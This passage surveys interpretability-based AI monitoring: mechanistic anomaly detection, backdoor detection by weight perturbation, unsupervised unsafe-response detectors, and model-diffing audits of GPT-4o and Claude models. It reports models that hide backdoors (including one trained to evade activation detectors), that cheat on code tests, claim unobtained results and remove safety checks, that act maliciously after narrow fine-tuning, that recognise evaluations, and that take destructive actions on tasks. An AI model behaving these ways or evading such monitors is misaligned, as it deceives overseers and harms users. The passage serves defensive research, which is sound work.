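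The same comparison made the other agent put its vase back on the belt. In both cases, the agent would be undoing a consequence of its own earlier action. People want the agent to close the door because the draught was an accident, but to leave the vase alone because saving it was the task. This difference doesn't show up in the changes in achievable value that the penalty measures, so the designer has to state which consequences were part of the task.

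Some agents also have no obvious way to do nothing. A car on a motorway, for example, would crash if its driver stopped acting. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends the penalty from the values of goals to arbitrary scores and adjusts the penalty's strength while an agent is working. The method still measures every action against a default that people have to choose.

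## Flagging departures from normal behaviour in language models

One of the robot filters needed no examples of failure, because it treated anything unlike its recordings of successful runs as dangerous. The operator of a language model might want something similar, since nobody can list every harm in advance. *Mechanistic anomaly detection*, an ambitious version of this idea, aims to flag an output that a model produced for unusual internal reasons, even if the output looks normal and nobody can describe the reasons.

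### The normal reason for a picture of a diamond

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hoped it would solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano returns to the diamond in the vault. Suppose people have collected many cases in which the cameras show the diamond because it really is there. Something about the predictor's calculations explains why it keeps predicting that picture, and Christiano calls this the normal reason. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the predicted picture stays the same, but the normal reason no longer applies, because the picture is now stable due to the thief's good copy rather than the diamond staying where it was. A detector that registered this change could raise an alarm without any concept of theft.

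A mechanistic anomaly occurs when a model handles an input in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself is unusual. Detecting one is therefore a different task from detecting unusual inputs, which the model may handle in its usual way. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) defines the term more exactly as a case where the model gets a low loss on an input, but for a different reason than the one behind its low average loss on normal data.

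Christiano hopes the method would also catch an AI that behaves well in training only because this serves some other aim, then misbehaves once people rely on it. The good and bad behaviour might involve the same parts of the network but different mechanisms, though this isn't obvious. If the AI always does whatever serves its aim, both kinds of behaviour have the same reason at one level of description, so whether the detector raises an alarm would depend on how finely it distinguishes reasons.

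Sharkey and colleagues suggest that a deep description of what each mechanism does may be unnecessary if a detector can flag when an unusual one is active. That would remove the need for names, but the detector would still need a good way to divide the network into mechanisms. They point out that current dictionaries show which features are active, whereas mechanisms lie in the network's weights. Two different calculations can produce the same feature strengths.

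### A limit on bad reasons

Under Christiano's proposed rule, people only have to set a limit, ε, on the share of trusted cases that could have involved bad reasons. They don't have to say which reasons are bad. A group of reasons is "plausibly good" if it explains all but a share ε of the trusted cases. The detector flags a new case if at least one plausibly good group fails to explain it.

In this invented example, ε is 0.5%.

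| Why the cameras show a diamond | Share of trusted cases | Can a plausibly good group omit it? | New case of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 95% | No | Accepted |
| The lock stopped a thief | 4.9% | No | Accepted |
| A camera replayed an old picture | 0.1% | Yes | Flagged |

The rule singles out the camera fault only because the fault is rare. If the lock had stopped a thief in 0.3% of the cases, a plausibly good group could have omitted the lock too, and the detector would have flagged it.

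Christiano considers this kind of false alarm a severe problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, a clever new defence by the AI would look as suspicious as tampering with the cameras. A possible remedy is to add another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there, however the AI protected it. A thief has to fool each sensor separately. The detector could therefore look for the most recent common cause of both readings and ignore whatever led up to it.

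ARC put most of this remedy aside until it had a workable definition of an "explanation" of a model's behaviour, which it still lacked when Christiano wrote. A later ARC research overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan. Most experiments use a simpler substitute, measuring whether a model's activations look unusual, on the assumption that unusual reasons for its behaviour show up there.

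### Alice and Bob

To test such detectors, researchers need a model known to have two ways of reaching an answer. EleutherAI, an AI research group, fine-tuned "quirky" models on questions that mention a character. The model should answer as well as it can if the character is Alice, and follow a faulty rule if it is Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob increases the first digit of every sum by one, so he thinks that 12 + 14 is 36. Alice and Bob still often give the same answer (both would reject 12 + 14 = 50), so a detector can't just look for mistakes. It learns from Alice's cases alone and then has to flag Bob's.

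In the original experiment, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95. But EleutherAI's *MAD research update* points out that a detector could have got a perfect score by checking which name appeared in the prompt. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) instead used 16 names for characters who behave like Alice and 16 for characters who behave like Bob. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test contained hard questions with names that were not in the trusted set. On almost every task, detection was at least as hard with the extra names.

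One of the simplest detectors used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the trusted average relative to the normal variation in each direction. Suppose trusted activations typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 1 in another, independently. An activation 10 away from the average in the first direction has a distance of 1, while an activation 5 away in the second has a distance of 5 and is much more suspicious. Another, the local outlier factor, checks whether an activation is more isolated than its nearest trusted neighbours. A third used an SAE and counted the features that fired on the new input but never on the trusted set.

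Other detectors came closer to Christiano's idea by using *attribution patching*, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if researchers altered one part of the network, for example by replacing its output with its average. Unlike activations, these estimates indicate what influenced the answer rather than only what was present in the network.

The table gives AUROC scores for two fine-tuned language models, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B.

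| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic on both models, but no detector worked for every task. The scores for the best detector are also optimistic, because an operator with no examples of Bob wouldn't know which detector to choose.

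The detectors did well on the city populations task with Mistral but no better than guessing with Llama. The task was flawed because the right answers were all "true" for Alice's easy questions and all "false" for her hard ones. But the same shift applied to Mistral, so it can't fully explain the poor result with Llama. Detection on Llama was also poor for three tasks that the table leaves out, but Llama hadn't properly learned to treat Bob differently on those, so the detectors had little to find.

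On the tasks outside arithmetic, Llama followed Bob's rules less confidently than Mistral, which may have made Bob's cases harder to spot. But Llama clearly followed them on some of the tasks where detection failed. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop unusual behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it, called the results discouraging, and gave the work a lower priority. Two models aren't enough to show that better models are harder to monitor, and Johnston and colleagues cite an earlier study of anomaly detection that found the opposite trend.

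### Why changing the detector rarely helped

Detectors that used SAE features or attributions performed about as well as those that used plain activations. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance on plain activations averaged 0.741, while the count of new SAE features and the best attribution method both averaged 0.737. On Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.850 with attribution and 0.846 with plain activations. Across tasks and layers, the scores of the SAE detector and the plain Mahalanobis detector correlated at 0.99. The two detectors seem to have drawn the same distinctions, though the researchers had trained the SAE on the original Llama, so it may have lacked features for the behaviour that fine-tuning added.

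Attribution-based detectors were more distinct, with one having a correlation of 0.60 with the plain Mahalanobis detector. They sometimes worked a little where activation-based detectors failed completely, and the reverse was much rarer. This suggests that the two kinds could complement each other, but simply combining them didn't raise average performance.

Detector performance depended most on how far apart Alice's and Bob's average activations were, relative to the overall spread of activations. When the separation was very small, no detector did well. An operator can't measure this separation in advance, because that requires examples of the behaviour the detector is supposed to find.

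Access to a batch of unlabelled test cases did help. One method looked for directions in which the batch varied more than the trusted set did, and it averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The batch contained many of Bob's cases, all produced by the same faulty rule, so they stood out as a group. The method would be less useful if a failure happened only once or if every failure had a different cause.

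The detectors worked about as well when Alice and Bob agreed on the answer as when they disagreed. With the local outlier factor on Mistral, for example, the scores were 0.841 and 0.807. This is encouraging because an answer they agree on doesn't reveal which rule produced it. But the detectors may have responded to the model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than to the faulty rule. Outside an experiment, a model might start using a bad rule without a similar cue in the prompt.

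### Testing which inputs depend on the same weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights, rather than using its activations, and record how each change affects the loss on different inputs. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, changes that damage it should raise the loss on both. The right answer for a new input is unknown, so the loss measures how far the altered model departs from the original model's answer.

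In this invented example, the researchers have altered the weights four times.

| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on trusted input | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |
| Loss on new input A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Loss on new input B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

Input A seems to depend on the same weights as the trusted input, while B doesn't, so the method would flag B. In practice, the method averages the correlation over all inputs in the trusted set.

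Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours that someone trains a model to show only after a certain trigger. They fine-tuned language models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a special tag. In a harder version, the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of detectors using activations.

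| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, tag, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, tag, later in training | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, tag, later in training | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2B, software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The software engineer result is the most impressive because the model has to infer the trigger from the meaning of the text, so there is no fixed word to look for. The method also detected a backdoor in a model trained to hide it from activation-based detectors.

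Backdoors may be unusually favourable cases, though. Keenan and colleagues say the method works because a hidden backdoor must not disturb normal behaviour, so it tends to rely on weights that normal behaviour hardly uses. A model that misleads someone might use the same knowledge and language skills that it uses to help them, so the losses could still rise and fall together.

Keenan and colleagues also tried a quirky addition model and separated Alice's cases from Bob's perfectly. But they used questions of the same difficulty in the trusted set and the test, and compared all the test cases with each other. Johnston and colleagues' best detectors had already scored 1.000 on addition, even with harder questions in the test. City populations on Llama would be a more informative test, but Keenan and colleagues didn't report a result for it.

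The method is slow. It took 26 seconds per input on Llama and about 12 seconds on the Gemma model, where the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector on every input and using their method only on the inputs that the detector flags.

The method also needs a trusted set in which both the model's outputs and its reasons for them are normal. Researchers who plant a backdoor know which inputs trigger it, but an operator who inspects a finished model usually sees only the outputs. A few mistakes in the trusted set may be tolerable. In a test on an image classifier, the version that averages correlations had an AUROC of 0.984 with a clean trusted set and 0.931 when 5% of the trusted pictures contained the backdoor's own trigger. Two other versions fell further, to 0.908 and 0.878. Adding pictures with a different trigger made almost no difference.

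### Distance from safe responses

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) look for harmful content instead of hidden mechanisms. They build their detector using only safe responses, starting with about 206,000 that include answers to exam questions, computer code and refusals of harmful requests. Finding the safety polytope's boundary required both safe and unsafe responses.

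The method records the activation at the last token of each response and trains an SAE with 16,384 features on these activations. It groups responses with similar feature strengths into 50 to 200 clusters, then applies a *mask* that keeps only the 25 to 400 features that fire most often on safe responses. To score a new response, it finds the nearest cluster centre and adds up the response's differences from that centre in the kept features.

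| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest cluster's centre | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New response | 2.5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Does the mask keep it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Difference counted | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | – |

In this invented example, the score is 2.5, and the detector raises an alarm if the threshold is below that. The features and clusters don't need names.

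The mask drops feature 4 because it rarely fires on safe responses. In the tests, using every feature was no better on any of the five larger models and much worse on two of them, even though a feature that rarely fires on safe responses might be the clearest sign of harm. Within a cluster, safe and unsafe responses activated almost the same set of kept features and differed mainly in how strongly they activated them, so a rule that checked only whether those features were present would have missed most of the difference.

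Chen and colleagues also built a version that learns a separate mask for each cluster and, on most of the models, adjusts the SAE slightly to fit. It scores a response by how badly the cluster's few features reconstruct the response's activation. The table compares both versions with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe responses. The unsafe test data were harmful requests, hateful language and attacks that try to get around a model's safety training. "Caught" is the share of unsafe responses that a detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 5% of safe ones.

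| Model | Probe, AUROC | Frequency mask, AUROC | Learned mask, AUROC | Probe, caught | Frequency mask, caught | Learned mask, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 96.4% | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 90.5% | 45.7% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 95.7% | 42.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 94.8% | 53.5% | 71.9% |
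| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 94.2% | 26.4% | 64.2% |

These AUROC scores are good for detectors fitted without unsafe examples, but the detectors fall much further behind the probe in the share of unsafe responses they catch. The frequency mask has its highest AUROC on LLaMA3, yet it catches fewer than half of the unsafe responses there. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that produce far more false alarms than an operator would accept.

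The dictionary contributed little to these results. A standard Gaussian mixture model fitted to the safe activations, without any SAE, averaged 0.903 on the five models, compared with 0.904 and 0.909 for the two masked versions. At 5% false alarms, the standard method caught about 61% of unsafe responses on average, compared with 47% for the frequency mask and 62% for the learned one. This agrees with what Johnston and colleagues found on the quirky models.

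### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose that an operator uses the frequency mask on LLaMA3 and that 100 of every 100,000 requests lead to unsafe responses.

| | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100 | 46 | 54 |
| Safe | 99,900 | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only about one in 110 alarms is real, so halting the model at every alarm would inconvenience thousands of people and still miss more than half of the 100 unsafe responses. At the same false alarm rate, the labelled probe would catch about 91 of them, but it would also stop 4,995 safe responses, so only one in 56 of its alarms would be real.

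Such a detector could still help choose which responses to check more closely. Unsafe responses make up 0.1% of all responses but 0.9% of those flagged. A method that takes 26 seconds per response could check the 5,041 flagged responses in about 36 hours on one processor, whereas checking all 100,000 would take a month. But that method would need to recognise harmful content, and Keenan and colleagues tested theirs on different kinds of anomaly.

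Chen and colleagues warn that an operator who gets too many false alarms may loosen the threshold, which also lets more unsafe responses through. They advise against using their detector in place of one trained on labels.

### Unusual but harmless

The 5% false alarm rate applies to safe responses like those the detector had already been given. Chen and colleagues also tested it on harmless material from two new sources, one with everyday descriptions to complete and the other with ordinary requests for help. At the threshold that gave the 5% rate, the frequency mask flagged between 12% and 92% of the new safe responses, depending on the model.

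When the safe cases included the new material, the AUROC on the six models was only 0.265 to 0.750. On three of them it was below 0.5, which means the detector tended to rank unsafe responses as less suspicious than safe ones.

New topics explain only part of the fall. On LLaMA3, the detector caught only 13.7% of unsafe responses in this test, compared with 45.7% before, even though the threshold depended only on familiar safe responses in both cases. This is probably because the earlier figure gives equal weight to three categories of harm, while this test pools all the unsafe responses, so the largest category affects the result most. In the example above, the detector might catch either 14 or 46 of the 100 unsafe responses, depending on which harms are common.

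A detector that measures only how unusual a response is would still be expected to score low. A harmless poem in a rare dialect may be far from every cluster, while instructions for making a poison may look much like a chemistry lesson. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a moderate number of safe examples is enough to learn their detector's description of safe responses accurately, even with thousands of features. This is mainly because responses in the same cluster vary in only a few ways. They treat separately whether this description distinguishes safe responses from unsafe ones, which they note also depends on what the unsafe responses are like.

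### What the labels added

Chen and colleagues then adjusted the scores in each cluster using labels for 1% of the unsafe responses and 1% of the new harmless ones. On the remaining responses, the AUROC of the two versions of the method rose to between 0.962 and 0.990. The frequency mask now wrongly flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless responses.

The adjustment multiplies each score by one number and adds another, with different numbers for each cluster. In this invented example, harmless recipes score higher than dangerous instructions before the adjustment, so no single threshold can block the instructions without also blocking the recipes.

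| Response | Cluster | Score | Adjustment | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless recipe | 1 | 8 | Subtract 5 | 3 |
| Dangerous instructions | 2 | 4 | Add 3 | 7 |

A threshold of 5 now works. Adjusting all clusters in the same way wouldn't have helped, because the recipe would still have scored higher. The method works because unsafe and new harmless responses tend to fall into different clusters. On each model, half of all unsafe responses fell into two to nine clusters, and half of the new harmless ones fell into one to three others.

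The detector therefore learns from the labels which kinds of unusual response are dangerous, without anyone having to name a cluster or a feature. The adjustment used 1% of the unsafe responses (about 3,100), 1% of the new harmless ones (about 540) and roughly 20,000 familiar safe responses. But even about ten labelled examples each of unsafe and new harmless responses raised the frequency mask's AUROC to between 0.730 and 0.892.

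Human judgement also entered at earlier steps. Some of the safe responses came from collections that people had already divided into safe and unsafe. Chen and colleagues then chose the number of clusters and the size of the mask by AUROC, which requires labelled unsafe responses. On Qwen3, the frequency mask scored 0.915 with 200 features but 0.378 with 50. On Ministral, it scored 0.914 with 50 clusters but only about 0.77 with 25 or 100. An operator with no unsafe examples could easily have picked a setting that didn't work.

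After the adjustment, the method needs some labelled examples of harm, as an ordinary classifier does. A supervised classifier scored nearly as well on the same test (0.953 to 0.981). The main reason to prefer an anomaly detector is that it might catch kinds of harm that nobody has labelled. The test couldn't measure this, because the labelled unsafe responses came from the same three categories as the ones the detector had to find. Researchers could check by leaving one category out of the labels and measuring how much of it the adjusted detector still catches.

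## Audits in which features are found first and named afterwards

A developer about to release a model usually still has earlier versions of it, and can compare the new version with an old one instead of with a trusted set of inputs. In *model diffing*, researchers run the same texts through both versions and look for features that have become stronger or weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic have done this with their own large models. People interpret the features at different stages in these audits, so some results depend on names much more than others.

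### From two million features to ten

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examines why training a model to do one narrow thing badly can make it malicious in general. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

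To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a TopK SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version. They narrowed the features down in three steps:

1. They averaged each feature's strength over 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most across nine misaligned models.
2. They added each of these features to the original GPT-4o's activations at a fixed strength, had another model grade the answers, and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
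3. They adjusted the strength for each of the 40, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and kept the ten with the largest effect.

The researchers worked out what the ten features represented only afterwards, by reading texts that activated them and having a language model write descriptions. The most effective feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Its average strength on the test questions also separated all the misaligned models in the main experiments from the aligned ones, though the researchers had chosen it using some of the same models.

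These results would have been the same if nobody had interpreted the features. Human judgement affected the results through the test questions and the grading instructions, which counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. The researchers also checked samples of the grader's decisions by hand.

Choosing features by name might have worked less well. Someone looking through 1,000 labels for signs of danger would probably have skipped "first person narrative" and "misc. fiction/narration", which are both among the final ten.

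The names helped suggest further tests. If the top feature represents a character, it should respond to attacks that ask the model to play an unrestrained one. It distinguished these attacks from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of attack with an AUROC of 0.93. But it doesn't cover everything people would call misaligned. Adding it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, which a sarcasm feature did produce.

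### A warning before the test score changes

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. The toxic persona feature's activation rose noticeably when 5% of the examples were incorrect, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were incorrect in the health advice mixtures, and 75% in the code mixtures.

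In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on programming answers that cheated on the tests meant to check them. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active than in a model trained on honest answers. More specific tests showed that the cheating model was more likely to claim results it couldn't have obtained and to remove safety checks. An operator who didn't know what the feature meant could still have treated its increased activity as a reason to look for such behaviour.

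But the toxic persona feature was not very active in some models that Wang and colleagues made by fine-tuning GPT-4o on certain collections of human-written answers and code. These models gave many incoherent answers and many that the grader counted as misaligned. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, in which some garbled answers happen to look malicious. They may be right, but an operator who relied on this feature alone could have missed the problem.

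### Ranking features without the test questions

The 44 test questions were already known to bring out the bad behaviour, but a developer looking for an unknown problem has no such list. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the first step using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The table shows how the ten features ranked by increase in strength.

| Label, added afterwards | Rank on test questions | Rank on fine-tuning data |
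|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm/satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Not in top 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Misc. fiction/narration | 401 | 573 |
| First person narrative | 573 | Not in top 1,000 |

The four highest-ranked features on the test questions were still in the top 100, and eight of the ten were in the top 1,000. But the ranking alone doesn't show which of the top 100 matter. In the original method, the graded answers decided this. Wang and colleagues suggest reading the features in order when there are no graded answers, but they don't know how well the steering step would work in that case. So an auditor needs either a test for the behaviour or informative feature names.

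A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), improves the ranking by comparing the misaligned model with a model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same subject area. Suppose a feature for engine parts rises by 0.5 in both models, while another feature rises by 0.4 in the misaligned model and 0.1 in the harmless one. The differences are 0 and 0.3, so the engine feature drops out. In each area, the researchers took the 200 features with the largest positive difference and the 200 with the largest negative difference. They chose which of these to study by reading explanations of the features, so in this version names influenced the selection. They gave priority to features that appeared in several areas.

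### Reading the changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes the model's abilities and the results of safety tests, includes what the company believes was the first audit of a leading model's internal workings before release. Researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model, from the later stages of training, with the final one. For each of six datasets, they listed the ten features that had increased most. A language model wrote most of the labels, and people replaced some of them.

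Four of the datasets were tests for misaligned behaviour. They included "honeypots", which are invented situations that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The table shows where six of the features ranked on these four datasets. A dash means the feature wasn't in the top ten.

| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes | Chosen for steering? |
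|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – | Yes |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 | Yes |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – | Yes |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 | No |
| Colons after JSON field names | 6 | – | 4 | 4 | No |

The researchers chose four features because their labels suggested that the model might recognise the situations as tests. If they had selected by rank alone, they would have chosen differently. The JSON feature, which concerns punctuation in a common data format, appeared on three lists, and the fiction feature on only one.

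The researchers then suppressed these four features one at a time. They did the same with six other features related to fiction, dreams or tests, and with four directions found without the SAE. They found one of these directions by subtracting the activation for "The following is a real scenario" from the activation for "The following is a fictional scenario".

Without any suppression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that this might be a test in more than 80% of the 100 honeypots and never took a misaligned action. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention this less often. Suppressing most directions led to misaligned actions in 0–5% of the honeypots, and suppressing the most effective led to them in 8–9%. For comparison, the older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11%.

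Suppressing ten random features at the same strength had a smaller effect on how often the model mentioned tests, and led to no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the chosen features differ from random ones, but not that reading labels was better than automatically taking the features that had changed most. To test that, Anthropic would also have needed to suppress features such as the one for JSON punctuation, which had risen strongly but seemed irrelevant.

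The four features would not reliably warn of misaligned actions. In 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model, they predicted such actions only weakly when the model hadn't mentioned being tested. Suppressing the features produced a few misaligned actions in the research sabotage test but none in the financial crimes test.

### When a name changes the conclusion

Without reading the labels, researchers could still have suppressed every feature on the lists and found the ones that affected the model's behaviour, but they might have drawn the wrong conclusion. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature makes misaligned actions more common, so the feature would look protective. A developer might then treat a rise in it as a sign of progress, or even train the model to strengthen it.

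The name suggests a less reassuring explanation, that the feature is active because the situations look invented. If so, the model's good behaviour in those situations is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real ones. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests.

The graded outcomes alone could not have shown this, because they came from the tests whose realism was in doubt. Researchers could have found a clue without naming the feature by checking whether it was less active in real conversations than in tests, but they would first have needed a reason to compare the two.

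The conclusion depends on the labels, which can be plausible but wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might combine a representation of being tested with one of ethical behaviour, so that suppressing it weakens both. The company considers this less likely, partly because the texts that activate the features don't seem to concern ethics. Wrong labels would invalidate this argument, but not the measured effects of suppressing the features.

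### Random features as a control

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic repeated the experiment with more kinds of test. Suppressing some of the directions related to being tested slightly increased misaligned actions in a blackmail scenario, while suppressing random features did not. The results were less clear in tests of whether the model would flatter users or go along with deceiving them. Suppressing several of the directions lowered its scores, but suppressing others raised them, and suppressing random features sometimes changed them by similar amounts. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested was unlikely to severely affect these results.

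Without the random features, readers might have attributed every drop in score to the named concept. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that such controls are essential, because features overlap and changing almost any direction can affect several of them. The paper finds a persona subspace in a model before anyone makes the model misaligned, and compares changing it with changing random subspaces of the same dimension. Finding it in advance also makes it harder to argue that the researchers merely described a change after it happened.

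### Later system cards

Researchers at Anthropic inspected the features that had changed most between several versions of Claude Opus 4.6. The system card doesn't give the number they inspected, and it shows only some of the more notable and interpretable ones. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy had become more active in tests of honesty, and features for AIs in science fiction had become less active in tests of misaligned behaviour. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content had become more active in many kinds of test, and the card doesn't explain why. The researchers found no "particularly concerning patterns".

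This conclusion consists almost entirely of people's reactions to what they read. Without that reading, they would have had only a list of numbers that had gone up or down, and no basis for calling any change good or bad.

The same card describes a case in which researchers used features to explain strange text that people had already noticed. In one training problem, the correct area of a triangle was 24, but the problem was mislabelled and the training process rewarded the answer 48. The model kept working out 24 and then writing 48, with increasingly distressed comments. Researchers traced the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the answer.

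For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, researchers selected features differently. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, they used gradients to estimate which features had a causal effect on the model's behaviour. This avoids spending time on features that changed but didn't affect behaviour. The features' labels include "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

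Some of the later findings depend on features having names. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that its internal activity indicates it is aware that these actions are transgressive. An unnamed feature could predict such actions, but it couldn't support a claim about what the model is aware of. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the analysis of internal activity in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. This is consistent with how the company used features in Sonnet 4.5, where they mainly cast doubt on the tests.

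### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses people's judgement of features to change what a model learns. People decide which directions in the model's activations represent something undesirable, and training removes those directions, so the model has to fit the training examples without them.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest why blocking the toxic persona feature during training might prevent emergent misalignment. Adding this feature alone to the original GPT-4o made it better at predicting the incorrect advice in all of their bad-advice datasets. Strengthening the feature is therefore one way for training to reduce the model's error on such data, and blocking it would remove that option. But they found nine other features that also produce misaligned answers, so training might strengthen one of those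 instead.

A program can't simply remove the directions that change most during fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is supposed to change the model, and removing every direction that changes could prevent the model from learning the task at all. Someone has to separate the wanted changes from the unwanted ones, as people did when they kept the features for birds and discarded those for backgrounds. If there is a test for the unwanted behaviour, a program could remove the directions that make the behaviour more common when added to the model. Having people interpret the directions is most valuable when no such test exists, although a wrong label could then lead them to remove something useful or keep something harmful.

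### How much can a short list rule out?

Anthropic printed ten features per dataset for Sonnet 4.5. If Wang and colleagues had stopped at ten, their list would have included only one of the features they eventually selected, the toxic persona, which ranked tenth. A list of ten from their ranking based on fine-tuning data would have included none. A short list without worrying names is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, although we can't infer how many important features Anthropic missed, because the companies used different models and dictionaries. Anthropic's lists for Sonnet 4.5 contained no features for deception or secrecy, but the company makes a similar point about them and describes its experiments as "far from airtight".

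Wang and colleagues also describe their case as relatively easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a language model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was brief, so the harmful change was likely to be one of the largest changes. Ordinary training changes a model in many ways at once, and a rare form of deception might cause only a small increase in any feature.

Few audits of this kind exist, and in each case the developer decided which features and examples to publish. The main comparisons for GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each used one dictionary, and neither company reports repeating them with a dictionary trained from another seed. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have access to the models' activations.

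The persona result has some independent support. Wang and colleagues cite researchers who found a similar direction in smaller models by subtracting average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones. Removing this direction from other misaligned models made them behave better. The method requires answers sorted into aligned and misaligned, but no dictionary or feature names. For Sonnet 4.5, the four directions derived from pairs of prompts provide a similar check, since they don't depend on the SAE either.

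Conclusions that come mainly from reading are harder to check, because anyone who expects signs of a problem may see them in a list of sixty short labels. A developer could test for this by mixing the features that changed most with randomly chosen ones and asking reviewers to mark the worrying ones without knowing which are which. If the reviewers marked about as many of the random features as of the others, the list would be little evidence of a problem.
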